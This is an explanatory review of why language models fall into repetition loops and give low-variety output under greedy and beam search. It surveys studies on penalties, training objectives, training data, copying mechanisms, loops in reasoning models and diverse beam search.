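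Unrestricted sampling avoided loops but often produced nonsense. To measure overall quality, Holtzman and colleagues collected 20 human judgements on each of 200 passages per method and combined them with the model's probabilities into a score called HUSE. Higher scores mean the text is closer to human writing. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, unrestricted sampling 0.67 and top-k sampling with k = 40 scored 0.19. They did not have people rate greedy or beam search, so their evidence against these two methods consists of the repetition counts, the probabilities and the examples.

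### What newer models do

Larger models repeat themselves less, but only up to a certain size. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) generated text by greedy search with OPT models of different sizes and measured what share of the two-word sequences in each text were duplicates. The share fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and even the model with 66 billion parameters repeated itself a lot.

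Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on requests and good answers, had a bigger effect, reducing or increasing repetition depending on the answers. In greedy text from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 47.8% of two-word sequences were duplicates before instruction tuning and 15.1% were after tuning on Alpaca, a common instruction dataset. When Li and colleagues instead used instructions built from Wikipedia articles, which contain about twice as much repetition as Alpaca, the figure was 54.1%.

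More recent instruction-tuned models seldom loop on ordinary tasks when they use sampling. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which looped on at most 3.3% of competition mathematics problems and 0.5% of a broad set of academic questions. On tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits, the rates were 18% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2025, didn't loop on the ordinary questions but did on 5% to 7% of the loop-provoking tasks. Models that write out long chains of reasoning were more prone to repeat whole statements.

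Repetition also depends on the kind of text. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, with its recommended sampling settings, looped in none of its prose but in 21% of structured outputs such as tables and lists. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its prose and 16% of its structured outputs. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found repetitive or otherwise degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs when the prompt gave models no topic. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models.

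Greedy search still makes repetition worse. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on repetition in language models, reports that the same model had a degeneration rate of 26.6% with greedy search and 5.9% with sampling.

### How each repeat makes the next more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the feedback loop directly. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and then tested it as follows:

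1. Take a sentence, such as "I love oranges", and write it out many times in a row.
2. In each copy, record the probability that the model gives to every token of the sentence.
3. Compare these with the probabilities in the first copy, and check whether each token is now the model's top choice.

The experiment used 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words. After one earlier copy of the sentence, more than 90% of the tokens in all three groups had become more probable. With further copies, the average probability and the share of tokens that were the model's top choice both rose until they reached a ceiling. Even the random strings showed the effect, so it doesn't depend on the sentence making sense.

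Sentences that were more probable to begin with rose faster and higher in probability as they were repeated. This is a particular problem for greedy and beam search, because the sentences they produce are very probable from the start. People almost never repeat a whole sentence immediately, and only 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia data were repeats of this kind.

According to Chen and Wang, greedy search can't leave a loop exactly when the next token of the repeat is more probable than every other token at every position. A probability of 0.51 is always enough. With sampling, the chance of staying in the loop is the product of the probabilities along it. If a sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, greedy search is certain to repeat it, while unrestricted sampling repeats it with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and repeats it ten times in a row with a probability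 of about 0.37.

Beam search keeps several hypotheses, but the one that loops soon outscores the others. Repeating the looped sentence once more lowers a hypothesis's log-probability by only 0.1, whereas adding a new sentence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, lowers it by 6.9.

Nucleus sampling can also get stuck in a loop. With p = 0.9, it keeps only one candidate whenever a token's probability is at least 0.9, so it must continue the loop if every token in the repeated sentence reaches that level. Chen and Wang tested this on eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, repeating each passage up to 200 times. In 71% to 100% of passages, depending on the model, nucleus sampling could not leave the loop during the last ten repeats, while unrestricted sampling always could. Nucleus sampling therefore seems to avoid most loops by not starting them.

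In the experiment in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, replacing just two tokens at the start of a loop lowered the degeneration rate from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy search, and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling.

### Penalties and blocked word triples

The simplest remedies lower the scores of tokens that the text already contains, without changing the model. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every such token. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the number of times the token has occurred.

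Suppose the next token of a loop has a probability of 0.99 and the best token not yet in the text has 0.005. Their logits differ by ln(0.99/0.005), or about 5.3. A presence penalty of 1.2 is too small to change the greedy choice, however long the loop runs. A frequency penalty of 0.5 changes it once the loop token has occurred eleven times, when the total penalty reaches 5.5.

Chen and Wang's measurements with nucleus sampling show the same difference. In ten of their eleven models, 77% to 100% of passages still got stuck in inescapable repetition with a presence penalty of 1.0, while none did with a frequency penalty that counted the entire text. But such a penalty keeps growing for words that recur in any long text, including "the".

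DRY, a penalty popular with people who run models on their own computers, acts on repeated sequences instead of single words. If a token would extend a word-for-word repeat of M tokens, DRY subtracts

0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2)

from its logit, provided M is at least 2. For a repeat of ten tokens, that is about 70, which makes the token practically impossible. But mathematical derivations keep reusing the same expressions, and Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points. When a user asked for an exact repetition, the share of successful answers fell from above 90% to about 10%.

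DRY also misses some loops. To protect formatting, it restarts its count of repeated tokens after a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so the penalty stays small in text full of these marks. All 199 loops that Chen and Wang found with DRY on had at most seven tokens between marks. Chen and Wang replaced DRY's length rule with a count of how often the same 24 tokens had already been followed by the same token. With this change, mathematics accuracy returned to normal, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs looped until the length limit. However, the models usually produced fewer of the requested list items than with DRY.

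A stricter method blocks repeated word triples, or trigrams. At each step, the program assigns zero probability to any token that would complete a triple already in the output. This makes long verbatim loops impossible, and summarisation systems often combine it with beam search. Xu and colleagues point out that the rule also blocks necessary repeats, such as names and set phrases. In the unicorn story, it would have stopped the loop but also prevented the university's full name from appearing twice.

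### The training objective

Penalties reduce the repetition that the feedback loop produces. In 2020, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues argued in *Neural Text Generation With Unlikelihood Training* that the fault lies in the likelihood objective, the standard training goal of raising the probability of the next human-written token. In their view, this objective leaves models giving too much probability to repeats and frequent words.

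Their remedy adds a second loss that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021), which builds on the method, gives the loss at each step as

−Σ log(1 − p(c | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁))

where the sum covers every token c that the text already contains, except the correct next token. A repeated token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with 0.01 adds only 0.01. A further version has the model write its own continuations during training and applies the loss to tokens in sequences it has repeated. This gives the model practice with its own loops, which ordinary training never shows it.

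Xu and colleagues compared both versions with standard training and with their own method, DITTO. Each model received 50 words from Wikipedia and wrote 100 more with greedy search. MAUVE, in the last column, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for text closer to human writing overall.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity on human text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
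| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, human text only | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, also on the model's own text | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

The full unlikelihood method removed nearly all repeated sentences, but its text usually had little to do with the opening it was meant to continue. Both versions also made the model slightly worse at predicting human text. Unlikelihood training didn't break the feedback loop either, since a sentence's probability still rose when Xu and colleagues wrote it out repeatedly.

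DITTO trains a model on repeated sentences. It copies a sentence from the training data until the copies fill the training sequence, then trains the model to give the tokens in each copy half the probability they had in the previous copy. After this training, a sentence's probability falls quickly as it repeats. Human judges preferred the DITTO model's greedy text to the standard model's in 84% of comparisons. However, DITTO requires another round of training, and its text still contained 20 times as many repeated four-word sequences as human writing.

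These results show that a different objective can reduce repetition, but not that the standard objective causes it, because a model might learn to repeat itself only when something in the training data leads it to.

### Repetition in the training data

Li and colleagues looked for the cause of repetition in the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how repetitive they were, split each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. In every dataset, the models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text with greedy search. Their output was also more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

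Repetitive texts may differ from others in ways besides repetition, so Li and colleagues also ran an experiment on complete datasets. Their method, repetition dropout, randomly hides repeated word sequences from the model's attention during training, so the model must predict the next word without them. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table shows the share of duplicate two-word sequences in text generated by greedy search.

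| Dataset | Standard training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Court opinions | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

All these models used the likelihood objective, so it can't be enough on its own to produce loops. But prediction of human text got worse, with perplexity on the Wikipedia articles rising from 21.98 to 28.26.

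Much human repetition is useful, so a model can predict text less well when it can't see what came earlier. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs in Wikipedia articles. About half were grammatical, a quarter occurred because the language has few ways to say something, as with "pair of", and the remaining quarter related to the article's topic. When they hid the earlier occurrence, the model became noticeably worse at predicting the topic words but not the others. A model can therefore lower its training loss by learning to copy topic words, and may then copy where a person would not.

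They also argued, on weaker evidence, that other remedies work by reducing what the model learns from repeats. They tested an existing training method that favours words not yet in the text, and it lowered duplicates in the Wikipedia test from 47.1% to 12.5%. When they limited the method to repeated words, the figure was 17.5%, and with the same number of randomly chosen earlier words it was 23.0%. Targeting repeats helped, but the random version still achieved most of the reduction.

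### Words that many others lead to

Another theory attributes repetition to the structure of language. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) treats text generation as a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the words just before it. Some words are likely to follow many different words. The paper calls these high-inflow words and argues that text easily returns to them and so starts to repeat. Its remedy is to merge each high-inflow word with the word before it into a single vocabulary item, which requires retraining the model with the new vocabulary.

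Li and colleagues tested the remedy on the Wikipedia articles. Merging all high-inflow pairs, which make up 31.1% of the words, lowered duplicates only from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging just the pairs that repeated within a text, which make up 8.1%, lowered them almost as much, to 43.6%. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised duplicates to 52.4%, so inflow itself doesn't seem to be what matters.

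In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested the theory on existing models by running greedy search on each from 96 random pairs of tokens, showing the model only the last two tokens at each step, and recording where the text ended up. In 12 of 13 models, the most common end point was a high-inflow token, but frequent tokens tend to have high inflow anyway. Only one model's end point had unusually high inflow compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency.

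The Markov assumption is also hard to reconcile with the feedback loop. A model that uses only the last word or two gives the same probabilities after the tenth copy of a sentence as after the second, but Xu and colleagues found that the probability of repeating a sentence rises as the copies accumulate.

Vera Zúñiga's results also suggest that training data alone doesn't determine whether a model gets stuck. The Pythia and GPT-Neo model families learned from the same text. Both often arrived at the line-break token, but only the Pythia models then repeated it indefinitely. The difference must come from the design or training of the networks. However, the test is far from normal use. When he let the models see the last 16 tokens, four of six no longer got stuck on a single token.

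### Copying inside the network

Researchers who have looked for the parts of language models that do the copying usually suspect induction heads. These are parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. If the text so far is "a b c a b", such a head helps the model predict "c".

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied individual neurons in four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each model and compared every neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and the activity of the strongest ones kept growing as the repetition continued. These neurons were most common in the last layer, with a second, smaller peak in the middle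 of the network.

They then changed the neurons' activity while the models wrote new texts. Switching the neurons off when a repetition began reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and hardly worsened the model's predictions. Raising their activity in normal texts produced more repetition. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then began to copy sentences from before the change, which suggests that these neurons promote copying in general and don't just favour particular words.

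Most of the repetition remained after Hiraoka and Inui switched the neurons off, so other parts of the network must contribute. Raising the activity of random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer than raising the activity of these neurons, which may mean that almost any disturbance can push a model into a loop. The positions of the neurons they switched off matched those of induction heads fairly well in one model but not in two others.

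The training-data and copying explanations are compatible. Repetition dropout leaves the repeated words in the data and only stops the model from using earlier copies to predict later ones, so its success is also evidence that learned copying causes loops.

### When beam search removed the loops

Beam search can sometimes solve repetition instead of causing it. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that explains the program code of bank transactions. With greedy search, the system sometimes kept adding near-identical business rules, listing the same function call, or writing "endif" lines at the end of a flow chart. A job that normally took 28 minutes could then take up to 160.

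They tried a beam of 5 with and without early stopping, which ends the search once it has five complete outputs.

| Decoding method | Runs | Runs with loops |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 22 | 77.3% |
| Beam of 5, no early stopping | 10 | 60% |
| Beam of 5, early stopping | 20 | 0% |

Early stopping probably helps because an endless loop never produces a complete output, so five other hypotheses can finish and end the search. Without early stopping, the program may keep extending the loop because its tokens are so probable that its score hardly falls. Early stopping also worked with a beam of 10, but with a beam of 3, 5% of runs still looped.

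Wang and colleagues found that the beam of 5 needed five times as much memory for stored text as greedy search and took 18.6% longer than a greedy run without loops. A presence penalty of 1.2 needed less computation and stopped the repetition of business rules in all 30 test cases, but it didn't work for the function calls or flow charts. Further training on pairs of good and repetitive answers lowered the loop rate to between 0% and 2% for all three problems, but took 15 to 18 hours of GPU time per problem.

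The study covers three kinds of failure in one company's system, with few runs per setting. In each case, the correct output also has a clear end, such as the last function call in the code. A story or an article has no such fixed end and can continue in many ways. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2, 29% of passages generated by beam search with a beam width of 16 still ended in a loop.

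## Why do reasoning models loop under greedy decoding?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and with greedy search they often get stuck repeating part of it. On contest problems, one small model looped in 76% of its greedy responses. The best-supported explanation is that such models have learned some reasoning steps poorly. When a model can't identify the right next step, an easy step such as restating the problem becomes the most probable, and greedy search picks it every time. A higher temperature removes most of these loops, but the reasoning is often still longer than necessary.

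### Long chains of thought

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In the chain, it tries an approach, checks it, and often starts again with a word like "Wait". Some models learn this through reinforcement learning, which makes chains that lead to a correct answer more probable. Others, called students, learn it through distillation, which trains them on chains written by a larger model, the teacher.

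These chains are more likely to loop partly because they are so long. Suppose a text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling into a loop at each token. A 200-token answer would loop about 2% of the time, and a 30,000-token chain about 95% of the time. When reasoning, the model also goes back, for example to restate a fact or restart a calculation. It then faces nearly the same choice as before, and greedy search is likely to make the same choice again.

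Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that ordinary instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Phi-4 families looped very little on contest problems, while their reasoning counterparts looped a lot.

### What model makers advise

Model makers warn users about these loops. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 models "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Qwen recommends 0.6 when its Qwen3 models reason before answering, and tells users "DO NOT use greedy decoding".

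For newer models, the recommended temperature is higher. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics. Together AI, which hosts models, reports in its guide *prompting deepseek r1* that DeepSeek also recommends 1.0 for its later V4 Pro, because lower temperatures can make the chain of thought collapse.

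Users can no longer select greedy search for some recent models, though loops may or may not be the reason. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page states that the model ignores any temperature a user sets, and that setting a frequency or presence penalty causes an error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 also ignores the temperature setting.

### How often models loop on contest problems

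Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. For each problem, they generated 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

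This definition is strict for a reason. When they counted any 10-token sequence that appeared ten times, the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49%. But nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a calculation that kept using the same expression. With the strict definition, the rates at temperature 0 were:

| Model | Parameters | Responses with loops |
|---|---|---|
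| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

The R1-Distill models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Within each family, larger models looped less, and the OpenThinker3 models looped more than the model they were distilled from. Pipis and colleagues found the same pattern on 198 graduate-level science questions.

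Models also looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the hardest third with the easiest third. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then repeated indefinitely that they were about to present it.

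Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would produce the same text under greedy decoding, so it would loop just as often. The difference between 30% and 4% must therefore come from what the student failed to learn. But the comparison doesn't explain why the teacher itself loops, or show which errors matter.

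### A hard step forward and an easy step back

In one example, the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped on a problem that divides twelve letters into six pairs. Each pair, written in alphabetical order, forms a two-letter word, and the question is how likely the last word in the sorted list is to contain G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, but then kept restating that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order.

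They cut the text off just before the final loop and had both models continue it with greedy search, five times each. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for useful insights into the problem. GPT-5 found an insight in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and 1 of the student's.

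Pipis and colleagues call this pattern risk aversion, and it follows from how a model learns. Suppose at some point the teacher takes the right step forward with probability 0.7 and goes back to an earlier point with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every problem. The right step is harder to learn because it differs from problem to problem. If the student can't tell it from four other steps, the best it can do in training is to divide the 0.7 equally among the five, giving each 0.14. Going back still has probability 0.3, so it is now the most probable step. Greedy search always picks the most probable step, so it goes back, returns to the same point, and goes back again.

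More generally, if the teacher goes back with probability p and the student can't distinguish n possible steps forward, going back wins when

p > (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3, three such steps are enough, since each then gets a probability of only 0.23. Even a student that has learned every other step correctly may never finish.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small Transformer to navigate a network of points. A start point leads to a junction, five four-step paths branch from it, and the goal is at the end of one of them. In the training examples, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard, because every later point has a single way forward.

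With greedy search, the trained model often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, although picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When they shortened the paths to two steps, the model learned to choose the right one, and the loops disappeared. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Pipis and colleagues had to retrain the models after a reader noticed an error in how they handled padding, the filler that makes training examples equally long.)

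### Making the same mistake again

In another example, the same OpenThinker3 model made progress but kept repeating an error. It was asked to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. A mistake about the sum of the digits led it to a contradiction. It started over, made the same mistake, and reached the same contradiction several more times.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with the same network of paths but no hard choice. In the new training examples, the walk picked one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. An ideal model would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by up to about 0.05, and it tended to favour the same paths on every visit to the junction.

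Suppose the model gives a wrong path a probability of 0.23 and the right one 0.19. Greedy search takes the wrong path on every visit until that ranking changes, while sampling takes the right one on about one visit in five. In the experiment, greedy search reached the goal in 44% of tests and took its most frequent path in each test 11.8 times on average. At temperatures above 0, the model reached the goal in about 99% of tests and took its most frequent path at most about twice on average.

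The most probable path was the same in 80% of pairs of consecutive visits. The model copying its previous choice does not seem to explain this, because the second most probable path, which greedy search never takes, also stayed the same in 60% of pairs. The errors therefore seem to lie in the learned probabilities. Greedy search would be a poor fit even without these errors, because five equal probabilities would not steer it towards a new path.

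Pipis and colleagues solved the problem by changing the training examples. They lowered the probability of each path by 0.1 once the walk had visited it and shared the difference among the unvisited paths. The model learned to try new paths, and greedy search then reached the goal every time without repeating a path.

The feedback described in the previous section makes a loop harder to leave once it has begun. When 1 in 1,000 training examples was an endless loop, the model's probability of going back rose towards 1 as it kept looping.

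### What a higher temperature changes

All nine models looped less as the temperature rose, and the loops largely disappeared at the higher settings. But the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Sampling lets a model leave the loop without making the right step more probable. In the letter-pair problem, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased the student continuations with a useful insight from 1 to 8 out of 50, while the teacher had 32.

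The experiments with paths suggest that a higher temperature is enough when the model has only small errors, but not when it faces a hard choice. With only small errors, the model's walks at a temperature of 1 were about 30 tokens long, the same as an ideal model's. For the hard choice at the junction, Pipis and colleagues trained the model on examples that sometimes tried a wrong path first. At a temperature of 1, this model needed 67 tokens on average, compared with 25 for an ideal model, and reached the goal in only 72% of tests.

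Sampling can also make answers more accurate. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that the smallest R1-Distill-Qwen model solved 61.7% of a set of mathematics problems with greedy search and 73.3% with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The paper attributes the difference to loops and to responses that reached the length limit.

Less obvious loops may persist under sampling. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) examined only failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems, and counted an attempt as looping if the model kept resuming from a step it had already found to be wrong, even in different words. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen model, 83% of failed attempts looped under greedy decoding and 48% under nucleus sampling. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the figures were 44% and 28%.

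### Repeated digits and repeated statements

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan and colleagues distinguish loops of digits, which occur in long calculations, from loops of whole statements. They tested the open models under three sampling settings on tasks designed to provoke loops, including long calculations and logic puzzles. The later settings raise the temperature and also let the models choose from more tokens. The table shows the percentage of responses with each kind of loop.

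| Model | Kind of loop | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Statements | 61.4 | 44.9 | 3.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Digits | 30.6 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Statements | 45.4 | 36.0 | 2.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Digits | 21.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Statements | 33.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Digits | 19.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |

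A temperature of 1 nearly eliminated statement loops in the two R1-Distill models but left many digit loops, and in Phi-4-reasoning digit loops became more common. Some of these digit loops may not be failures, so the figures for statement loops are more reliable. For example, one task asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. A correct answer therefore has 700 zeros after the decimal point, which could count as a loop because the limit was 500 repeated digits.

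Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. In their tests at a temperature of 0.1, the total loop rate fell from 92% to 67% between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen models, but it didn't fall with size among the Qwen3 models. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 looped in 23% of responses, far less than the older 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models may loop less when the training is the same, but differences in training can matter more, which partly reconciles the two findings.

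There is less evidence about the largest models. Neither study ran greedy search on a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Duan and colleagues tested commercial models only at their default settings, where loops of statements were rare, occurring in 0.3% to 4.9% of responses to the loop-provoking tasks with reasoning turned on. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user also reported endless reasoning in 3% to 5% of requests when sending more than 100 at once. The model kept checking one value after another until it reached the length limit of up to 32,000 tokens.

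### Detecting a loop before it starts

Duan and colleagues also found that the reasoning often keeps returning to the same few ideas before the wording starts to repeat. Shortly before a statement loop, the text contains unusually many words such as "Wait", "But" and "Maybe", and the model's attention concentrates on them. These are correlations, so the words may be a symptom of the model being stuck rather than the cause.

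The early signs make it possible to predict a loop. For each sentence, Duan and colleagues' detector averages the network's internal state over the tokens and uses a simple classifier to turn the result into a score x, which is higher when the state resembles those found in loops. It then keeps a running total:

S_i = max(0, S_i₋₁ + x_i − r)

Here r is the average score of normal text, so the total S stays low unless scores are unusually high for some time. The detector raises an alarm when S has been above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Suppose r is −1, the threshold is 8, and an alarm takes three sentences. If the score rises to 1 and stays there, S grows by 2 per sentence, passes 8 at the fifth sentence and triggers the alarm at the seventh. A single odd sentence adds only 2, which soon disappears.

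With greedy search, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before they began, depending on the model, and gave an average of 37 to 51 sentences of warning. But it also raised an alarm in 24% to 34% of normal responses. For the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen model, the detector caught 76% of loops and had a false alarm rate of 28%. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 responses looped, the detector would catch 38 and raise 266 false alarms, so seven out of eight alarms would be wrong.

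False alarms do less harm if the response to them is mild. Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning finished in 88% of looping cases when they acted on the early warning, compared with 80% when they waited until the text repeated itself. These percentages count every case in which the reasoning ended, whether or not the answer was correct.

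### Taking the chain that finishes first

Another remedy resembles the early stopping that removed loops from beam search in the bank-transaction system: it follows several chains at once and stops when enough of them have finished. Xu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *DTS*, call their version Decoding Tree Sketching. It works as follows:

1. Sample one token at a time, as usual.
2. At certain tokens, split the chain into three, which continue with the three most probable next tokens.
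3. Extend all chains in parallel and keep splitting them, up to a maximum of 48.
4. Stop as soon as one chain ends, and return it. A slower version waits for eight chains to finish and takes the most common answer.

Unlike beam search, the method doesn't rank its partial outputs by probability, which turned out to be an advantage. For all four models and both years of AIME problems, the first chain to finish was correct more often than the chain with the highest length-normalised probability. With the smallest R1-Distill-Qwen model on the 2024 problems, the first chain to finish was correct 54.7% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the most probable chain. Xu, Lou and colleagues had found that shorter chains were more often correct, which helps explain why stopping early works.

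To decide where to split, the method uses two measures of the next-token probabilities p:

entropy H = −Σ p log p

varentropy V = Σ p (−log p − H)²

Entropy (H) is high when probability is spread over many tokens. Varentropy (V) is high when some tokens are much more probable than others. The method splits when H is at most 2.5 and V is at least 1.5. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and thirty others have 0.01 each, H is about 1.6 and V is about 3.8, so it splits. But it doesn't split when two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, because V is 0, even though an even choice between two continuations seems a natural place to explore both.

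The method still prevented most endless responses. Averaged over four sets of questions, the share of responses that reached the length limit fell from 17.5% to 2.7% for the smallest R1-Distill-Qwen model and from 9.3% to 1.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version. For two other small models, it fell from 3.1% and 4.8% to zero. The higher rates were measured with the sampling settings that the model makers recommend, so those responses ran on despite a higher temperature.

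## Why do the outputs lack variety?

Text from greedy and beam search lacks variety in three ways. The candidates within one beam are nearly identical, many different inputs get the same bland output, and the outputs use a much smaller vocabulary than people do. The search is the main cause of near-identical candidates, because the continuations of one high-scoring opening crowd out all the others. Both the search and the way models learn contribute to bland outputs and small vocabularies. Recent chat models give similar answers to the same request even when they sample, though researchers disagree about how much this similarity means.

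### Near-identical candidates in one beam

Beam search ends with several candidates, which often differ only in their last few words. Suppose a model captions a photo of a man on horseback with a beam of 2, and every caption starts with "a". The next word is "man" with a probability of 0.5 or "horse" with 0.35, and the beam keeps both. After "a man", the model gives "rides" 0.5 and "sits" 0.45. After "a horse", its best choice is "carries", at 0.6. The three best extensions are:

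- "a man rides": 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- "a man sits": 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225
- "a horse carries": 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21

The beam keeps the two captions about the man, so every later candidate starts with "a man". Candidates compete in the same way at each later step, and the shared beginning tends to grow until only the endings differ.

In *Diverse Beam Search*, Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) described this problem in captioning and translation. They objected that following many nearly identical paths wastes computation. They also considered near-identical candidates a serious handicap when an input, such as a picture, has several good outputs.

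Their alternative, diverse beam search, makes parts of the beam avoid each other's words:

1. Divide a beam of width B into G equal groups.
2. Extend the first group by one token with ordinary beam search.
3. For the next group, count how many hypotheses in the earlier groups have just added each token. Subtract λ from the token's score for each of them, then extend the group with ordinary beam search.
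4. Do the same for the remaining groups, then move on to the next token.
5. At the end, pool all B hypotheses and sort them by log-probability.

In the example, with two groups of one hypothesis each and λ set to 0.5, the first group chooses "man". The penalty then lowers the second group's score for "man" from −0.69 to −1.19, below the −1.05 of "horse", so the second group chooses "horse". A penalty under 0.36 would have been too small to change the choice.

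Values of λ between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well for most tasks, while very high values led to ungrammatical text. Vijayakumar and colleagues also tried penalising repeated word sequences and words with similar meanings, but simply counting identical tokens worked best. G worked best when every hypothesis had its own group. The first group is then equivalent to greedy search, so the method is guaranteed to do as well as greedy search but not as well as a full beam.

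The table gives their results with a beam of 20. SPICE measures how well the objects, attributes and relations in a caption match those in human captions. "Best of 20" is the score of the best candidate, which they identified using the human references.

| Task | Measure | Beam search | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | SPICE, top candidate | 16.27 | 16.78 |
| Captions (COCO) | SPICE, best of 20 | 27.34 | 28.09 |
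| Captions (COCO) | Distinct four-word sequences, relative to length | 5.67 | 13.44 |
| English–French | BLEU, top candidate | 13.52 | 13.69 |
| English–French | BLEU, best of 20 | 18.44 | 18.77 |
| English–French | Distinct four-word sequences, relative to length | 3.23 | 5.54 |

Variety rose much more than quality. In translation, the best of 20 varied candidates was only 0.33 BLEU points better than the best of 20 similar ones. People noticed a larger difference in image captions, preferring those from diverse beam search for 51% of simple images, 70% of average ones and 84% of complex ones, although the complex group had only 110 images.

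On a second set of pictures, the top caption from diverse beam search was also more probable than that from ordinary beam search, with an average log-probability of −6.53 against −6.91. Ordinary beam search had evidently missed captions that were more probable but began differently, because its candidates clustered around one opening.

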